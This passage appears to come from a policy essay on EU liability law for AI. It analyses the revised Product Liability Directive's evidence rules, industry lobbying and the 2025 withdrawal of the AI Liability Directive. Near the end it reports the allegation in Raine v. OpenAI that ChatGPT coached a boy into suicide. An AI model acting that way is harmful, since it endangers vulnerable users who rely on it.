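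Insurance Europe questioned whether insurers could calculate a premium at all, and it offered no percentage. To set a price, an insurer has to predict how many people will claim, how many will succeed and how much each claim will cost. The federation thought it unclear how courts would judge "complexity" or "likelihood", which makes the success rate harder to predict. It also expected disclosure to bring in opportunistic claims, and expected psychological harm to be difficult to value without a common definition. If insurers can't estimate these things, they will charge more to be safe or exclude the risk from the policy. This argument is sound for the first few years but becomes weaker as judgments accumulate and insurers can see how courts rule.

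The insurers' best point was about small claims. They argued that without the €500 threshold, proving a manufacturer's innocence would typically cost more than paying the claim, which would encourage fraud. If a customer demands €300 for a carpet and the defence would cost €3,000, a sensible insurer pays even when it doubts the story. But the customer has costs too, and few people hire a lawyer over €300. The danger is greater when an organisation brings thousands of such claims together, and Insurance Europe mentioned the EU's recent rules on collective actions.

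### The case for going further

Consumer organisations and victims' groups thought the old rules placed too heavy a burden on injured people. More than half of the consumer representatives who answered the consultation for the 2018 evaluation agreed that proving a defect was difficult. Groups representing people harmed by medicines said that if a side effect was unknown, the patient could not find the scientific evidence to prove it, and the company might escape liability because nobody could have discovered it. If the side effect was known, they said, the company had printed it in the leaflet, so the medicine was not defective.

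Some consumer bodies and victims' lawyers wanted a full reversal of the burden of proof, so that the manufacturer would have to show that its product was not defective. This would have helped the robot's owner more than even Parliament's wording, because she would not have needed any evidence of a defect. In the medicine cases, presumptions or a reversal can help a patient with an unknown side effect, but neither does much about the leaflet, because that problem concerns what counts as a defect.

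### Articles 9 and 10 of the adopted Directive

Article 9 of the adopted Directive requires a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible claim. This follows the Council's firmer wording; Parliament would have let the court decide whether to order disclosure. The defendant's own right to disclosure comes from Parliament's text, and Insurance Europe, CCIA Europe and the signatories of the October letter had requested it. To use it, the defendant must show that it needs the evidence to counter the claim.

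The claimant's right to disclosure is stronger than the defendant's. If the defendant fails to disclose, the court presumes a defect, but the Directive attaches no presumption to a claimant's failure to disclose and leaves any penalty to national law.

BusinessEurope got some of its safeguards, mostly in the recitals of the text published by the Council of the EU (2024). Under these, courts should avoid "non-specific searches" for irrelevant information and protect trade secrets by means such as redacted documents and closed hearings. The protection can continue after the case ends, which partly answers the worry about claimants who obtain evidence and then drop the case. But a defendant may have to create new documents by compiling or classifying the evidence it holds, and a court may require it to present complicated digital material in an understandable form. The Directive leaves national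 law to determine how specific a disclosure request must be, so claimants may still prefer some countries' courts to others, as BusinessEurope had feared.

Article 10 keeps the claimant's duty to prove damage, defect and causation, along with the Commission's presumptions, with small changes. An obvious malfunction now supports the presumption of defect if it happens during any "reasonably foreseeable use". In complex cases, the claimant must show that a defect or causal link is "likely". The negotiators chose this word over Parliament's "possible" and did not add CCIA Europe's "substantial". The court must also consider whether the claimant still faces excessive difficulties after the defendant has disclosed its evidence, so a company that explains its product well may prevent the presumption from applying.

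The Council of the EU text is unusually specific about AI. The claimant has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty. She also doesn't have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make causation harder to establish. This helps the robot's owner a good deal, because the rule is meant for people who can't explain the machine and would be useless to them if it required an explanation. The insurers had asked for objective criteria, and the recitals do list factors for judging complexity, including machine learning. They give much less guidance on "likely", beyond setting it below the usual standard of proof.

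#### The €500 and €1,000 thresholds

Article 6 omits the old €500 threshold for property damage, and Insurance Europe's proposal to keep it for disclosure failed. The 2018 evaluation had found that countries applied the threshold differently. Someone with €800 of damage could claim all of it in some countries but only €300 in Germany, which deducted the €500. BusinessEurope replied that this was a fault in how countries had written the rule into national law, and no reason to abolish it. But the evaluation also reported that in four out of five cases people did not claim because their damage was below the threshold. Consumer groups were concerned about these uncompensated losses, and insurers about the many new claims that might follow.

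Parliament proposed the €1,000 threshold, which applied only to data. Its draft covered destroyed or irreversibly corrupted data if the material loss exceeded that sum. CCIA Europe backed the threshold, and the October letter also asked for one as Parliament had proposed. Neither the governments' version nor the final law included one. The final law also dropped the word "irreversibly", though it still excludes data used for professional purposes.

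The new PLD also forbids member states to cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical products. The 1985 Directive had allowed such caps, at no less than €70 million. Bauer and Sisto wanted to keep them so that the risk would remain insurable. An insurer that wants a limit now has to write one into its policy, and the manufacturer has to pay whatever exceeds it.

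## The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive, 2024 to 2026

The evidence rules of the new PLD help only people who claim that a defective product harmed them. The Commission designed the AILD to help people who must instead prove fault under national law, but withdrew it before either Parliament or the Council had settled a position.

### What the AILD would have added

The Commission's proposal left most of fault-based liability to national law. Each country would still have decided what counts as fault, what damage a victim can claim for and how certain a court has to be. The directive would have added two measures to make it easier for victims to prove their claims.

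The proposed directive's first measure concerned disclosure of evidence. A job applicant might suspect, for example, that recruitment software ranked her low because she is a woman. Recruitment is one of the AI Act's high-risk categories, so Article 3 of the proposed directive would have let her seek evidence even before suing. She would first have had to ask the software's provider, or the employer using it, for the relevant records. If they refused and her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered them to disclose what was necessary and proportionate. If a defendant disobeyed such an order after she had sued, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care in question, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

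The second was a presumed causal link. Suppose the records show that the provider trained the software on data that did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria. That is a fault, but she would normally also have to show how the bad data caused her low ranking, which may be impossible with an opaque system. Under Article 4, the court would have presumed this link if the fault was reasonably likely to have influenced the output. The provider could have rebutted the presumption, for instance by retraining the software on good data and showing that it still ranked her just as low.

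She would still have had to prove that the low ranking was the reason she did not get the job, because the presumption covered only the causal link between the fault and the AI's output.

The directive would have helped claimants less when the AI system was not high-risk. Article 3 would not have applied, and the court would have presumed the causal link only if it found the link excessively difficult to prove. People who used an AI system privately and only switched it on as intended would have been exempt from the presumption.

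Recital 15 contained a larger gap, because the AILD would not have covered damage caused by a human decision when the AI had only supplied information or advice. If a recruiter read the ranking and then rejected the applicant, the applicant might have received no help at all. In *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Cristina Frattone objected that people often follow such advice without checking it properly. Frattone thought courts could have narrowed the gap by treating a decision that the AI had largely shaped as the AI's output, drawing on *Schufa*, a Court of Justice judgment on credit scoring.

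### How the trade bodies came to oppose it

BSA changed its position the most. It welcomed the AILD's aims in 2022, and in March 2023 it asked the legislators to remove AI from the PLD and regulate it through the AILD instead. It thought the AILD suited AI better because of its direct link to the AI Act, and it liked the planned review after five years. In January 2025 it called for the AILD's withdrawal, arguing in part that the PLD already covered AI (BSA, 2025).

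BSA's two positions were somewhat consistent, since it had complained in 2023 that two overlapping sets of rules would create uncertainty, and by 2025 it was too late to stop the PLD. But they would have affected victims very differently. Under the 2023 plan, the AILD would have helped the rejected applicant prove a claim, while the owner of a defective robot would have had to prove fault. Under the 2025 plan, the robot's owner could rely on strict liability, but the applicant had neither strict liability nor easier proof.

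BusinessEurope had backed a fault-based regime for AI "in principle" in its April 2023 paper, accepting that companies using the same AI system could otherwise face different liability in different countries. But it had many objections to the draft. It wanted the presumption to apply only to high-risk systems, and disclosure to cover only records that EU rules on AI already required. It feared that competitors would pose as "potential claimants" to obtain valuable information, which was a reasonable worry because disclosure could be requested before anyone had sued. It also wanted to delete the clause that let countries keep rules more favourable to victims.

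DigitalEurope had opposed new liability rules for AI since 2022. In its *Statement on the AI Liability Directive* (November 2024), Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl called the directive "simply not needed" now that the Product Liability Directive covered software. She added that the easiest burden to remove was one not yet in place.

In its first paper on the proposal, Insurance Europe wanted the AILD limited to high-risk systems and to actual failures of those systems. By January 2025 it wanted the Commission to withdraw the proposal, with the narrower scope as a fallback. One of its reasons was that victims might not know whether to claim under the PLD or the AILD. This is a poor argument for withdrawal, because the PLD leaves national fault claims in place. A victim of a defective AI system therefore has two possible claims with or without the AILD, and withdrawal only makes the fault claim harder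 to prove.

#### Compulsory insurance

Both papers also opposed compulsory insurance, which the AILD would not have introduced. Article 5 only scheduled the Commission's review of strict liability and compulsory insurance for five years after the deadline for national laws. In 2020, Parliament had suggested combining the two. In the Commission's consultations, most groups of respondents preferred some form of strict liability, with or without compulsory insurance, but larger businesses did not.

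Insurance Europe argued that compulsory insurance works only when the risks are similar and insurers have enough data, competition and reinsurance. It said that AI has too many different uses for the risks to be similar, and that there is no equivalent of the vehicle register to show who needs a policy. The federation expected higher premiums and warned that operators might take less care if they knew an insurer would pay.

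These are good reasons not to require one kind of policy for all AI. They are less persuasive for a narrow category such as delivery drones, whose risks are fairly similar and whose operators are easier to identify. The point about carelessness applies to liability insurance generally, including the policies insurers sell voluntarily. Insurers can deal with it by, for example, making the customer pay the first part of each claim.

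### The last months of the proposal

Parliament and the Council had suspended work on the AILD until they finished the AI Act. In July 2024 the European Commission sent them a version that matched the AI Act's final wording. That September, a study by Parliament's research service recommended extending the law to general-purpose AI and, preferably, turning it into a regulation on liability for all software. A regulation applies in every member state without national legislation. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led Parliament's work on the proposal, also wanted a regulation. Insurance Europe objected that this would disregard national legal traditions.

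On 29 January 2025, twelve associations called for the directive's withdrawal in a joint statement, MedTech Europe's *Industry Coalition Calls for Withdrawal of AI Liability Directive* (2025). The signatories included BSA, CCIA Europe, DOT Europe and associations of drug, medical device and appliance makers. DigitalEurope, BusinessEurope and Insurance Europe did not sign, although DigitalEurope and Insurance Europe made the same demand separately.

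The signatories wanted the EU to try out the PLD before adding anything to it. This was sensible for injuries caused by defective products, where the PLD might be enough, but the EU could learn little from that experience about people whose losses the PLD does not cover. The coalition also feared that the AILD would disrupt contracts that divide liability between businesses. The proposal dealt only with non-contractual claims, so a supplier and its customer could still have agreed which of them would ultimately bear the cost.

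In a footnote, the coalition wrote that Parliament's research service had confirmed "the absence of evidence of a clear legal gap". It cited the service's finding that the Commission's impact assessment had not made clear how the AILD would interact with the PLD and other initiatives. That is a criticism of the assessment and does not show that there was no gap. The service's later study had recommended broader rules.

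Thirteen days after the statement, on 11 February, the Commission listed the AILD for withdrawal in its 2025 work programme. CCIA Europe welcomed the decision the next day. Its *Tech Welcomes Red Tape Cutting Efforts by EU Commission* (2025) attributed the decision to the concerns of industry, several member states and members of Parliament, and complained that 30% of the Commission's new initiatives still targeted the digital economy. In May, Parliament's internal market committee called the AILD premature and unnecessary and asked the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

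### Why the Commission gave up

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the Commission's stated reason for the withdrawal was "No foreseeable agreement". Governments had doubts before the coalition's statement. *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* (Nannini, 2025) reports that by October 2024 France thought the proposal might "do more harm than good". Belgium, Czechia and Austria also had reservations. Several governments disliked the disclosure article because their courts had no comparable procedure, and even sympathetic ones, such as the Netherlands and Sweden, found the text too complicated.

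It's less clear that these doubts would have prevented a deal. The Council adopts laws like this by qualified majority, and blocking one normally takes at least four governments that represent more than 35% of the EU's population. France, Belgium, Czechia and Austria represent about 22%, so they would have needed a large ally such as Germany, or several smaller ones. When the Commission gave up on the directive, the governments had held only preliminary discussions, and Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, was interested in continuing.

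Some observers suspected American pressure. On the day the Commission announced its decision, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at an AI summit in Paris. Nannini thought the timing suggested a deliberate move towards American priorities. But the speech itself is unlikely to have caused a decision that the Commission adopted the same day, and a draft opinion from Parliament's internal market committee had already recommended rejecting the proposal in January. Earlier pressure may have had some influence. Frattone also thought this possible but pointed out that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

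Voss blamed lobbying, telling the IAPP that the Commission had "caved" to technology companies that were terrified of being held accountable. The coalition issued its statement shortly before the decision, and both the coalition and the Commission cited simplification and competitiveness. But those ideas were already common in Brussels after Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness the previous September. Industry may also have influenced the governments that raised doubts in 2024, or it may just have agreed with them, as DigitalEurope said it did.

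The Commission was also divided. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers, users see EU's AI liability law dropped* that the digital commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, pushed strongly for withdrawal, while Michael McGrath, who was responsible for the proposal, was "not fully invested" in defending it. The most likely explanation is that the Commission was looking for laws to drop and chose one that few governments would miss. Lobbying probably made that choice easier, but the timing alone can't show that it was decisive.

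### Did the new PLD make the AILD redundant?

DigitalEurope's argument works for someone who suffers a physical injury from a defective AI system and can sue the manufacturer. Strict liability usually serves that person better than a fault claim would. It does not work for harms that the PLD leaves out:

| Harm | Covered by the new PLD? | What the AILD could have added |
|---|---|---|
| A defective home robot breaks its owner's wrist | Yes | Little |
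| Recruitment software discriminates against an applicant | No | Disclosure and the presumed link, unless a human made the decision |
| Flawed investment software loses a user's savings | No | At most the presumed link, and only where national law compensates the loss |
| A defective AI system wrecks a machine used only for business | No | The presumed link, and disclosure if the system is high-risk |
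| A firm flies a sound drone in a gale and injures a pedestrian | No | The presumed link, and disclosure if the system is high-risk |

The European Law Institute considers discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people typical harms of AI, and notes that the PLD will often not compensate them. Insurance Europe countered that national law already deals with such harms, and that nobody had proved they would be central to future AI claims. Peter Craddock, a lawyer at Keller and Heckman, similarly told the IAPP that a victim of discrimination by AI can still sue under national law. In his view, the differences between countries do not usually change the outcome much.

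EU equality law already helps a job applicant rejected through AI software in a claim against the employer. Once she presents facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. But she may not have those facts without access to the software's records, and the rule helps her less against the company that built the software. The AI Act gives her a right to an explanation in some cases and a right to complain to an authority, but no claim for compensation. The AI Liability Directive would therefore have filled a gap, though a narrower one than its supporters sometimes suggested.

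Critics of the withdrawal also argued that it was bad for business. CEPS's *An AI Liability Regulation would complete the EU's AI strategy* (2025), a commentary from a Brussels think tank, warned that companies would face 27 national liability regimes, which only the largest could easily afford. Nannini likewise thought that small European firms would suffer most. But the AILD would have left those regimes largely in place, because it harmonised just two rules of evidence and let countries keep rules more generous to victims. Frattone concludes, more convincingly, that companies would still have needed experts in each country's law, so the withdrawal hurt victims more than businesses.

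CEPS thought the AILD was too cautious and cited an estimate that new AI liability rules could add up to €498.3 billion in value to the EU economy, counting wider effects such as fewer accidents. The estimate comes from a study done in 2020, two years before the Commission proposed the AILD, so it does not measure what the EU lost when the Commission withdrew the directive.

### Attempts at revival and the first AI lawsuits

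In April 2025, Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of Parliament, asked the Commission to include an updated liability proposal in the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. According to Nannini, they recalled that negotiators had left safeguards out of the AI Act on the promise that the AILD would provide them. If so, the Commission withdrew those safeguards after the AI Act had already become law without them. CEPS wanted a regulation that would reverse the burden of proof, apply strict liability to AI practices banned by the AI Act and let victims pursue the developers of the underlying models. The Commission had said in its work programme that it would consider another proposal or a different approach. In June 2026 the European Law Institute noted that the EU still had no common rules on liability for negligently causing personal injury.

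By then the number of lawsuits had grown, and the Institute counted thousands in the United States against providers of social media, chatbots and similar services. Most of those it described concern social media, and one group of cases in California combines more than 1,900. A Los Angeles jury has found Meta and YouTube liable for the design of their platforms and for failing to warn of the risks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself claim that ChatGPT coached him into suicide. The Institute expects similar cases in Europe.

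DigitalEurope's remark in 2022 that there were very few AI lawsuits is therefore out of date, at least for the United States. BusinessEurope made the same argument in 2023 and quoted the Commission's impact assessment, which said that no court cases were available because the AI systems most likely to cause legal difficulties were mostly not yet on the market. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the Commission presented its proposals. We can't use the number of American lawsuits to predict the number in Europe, though, because American claimants have much wider access to a company's documents and often pay their lawyers only if they win.

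The chatbot cases are also weak evidence that Europe needed the AILD. A European family in the Raines' position could try a strict liability claim under the PLD, which covers death. If they sued for negligence instead, the AILD would have helped them connect the company's fault to what the chatbot wrote, but not prove that the chatbot's words caused the death, which is likely to be harder. A court might also have read recital 15 as excluding the claim, because the chatbot gave advice and a person acted on it. The rejected job applicant had more to gain from the AILD.

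### National laws and the December 2026 deadline

European claimants can use the PLD's new rules only once their country has written them into national law, and preparations have been slow. In June 2026, six months before the 9 December deadline, Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that about a third of member states had published draft bills. Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), which covers central and south-eastern Europe, described progress there as uneven. Some governments will probably miss the deadline.

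A directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private company. Suppose a medical app that reaches the market in January 2027 wrongly tells a user that her skin cancer is harmless, and her country has not yet changed its law. She would have to sue the developer under the old national rules. The judge would have to interpret those rules in line with the new PLD as far as their wording allows, but might not be able to treat an app as a "movable". If so, the user might be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline, but only in a separate and more difficult lawsuit.
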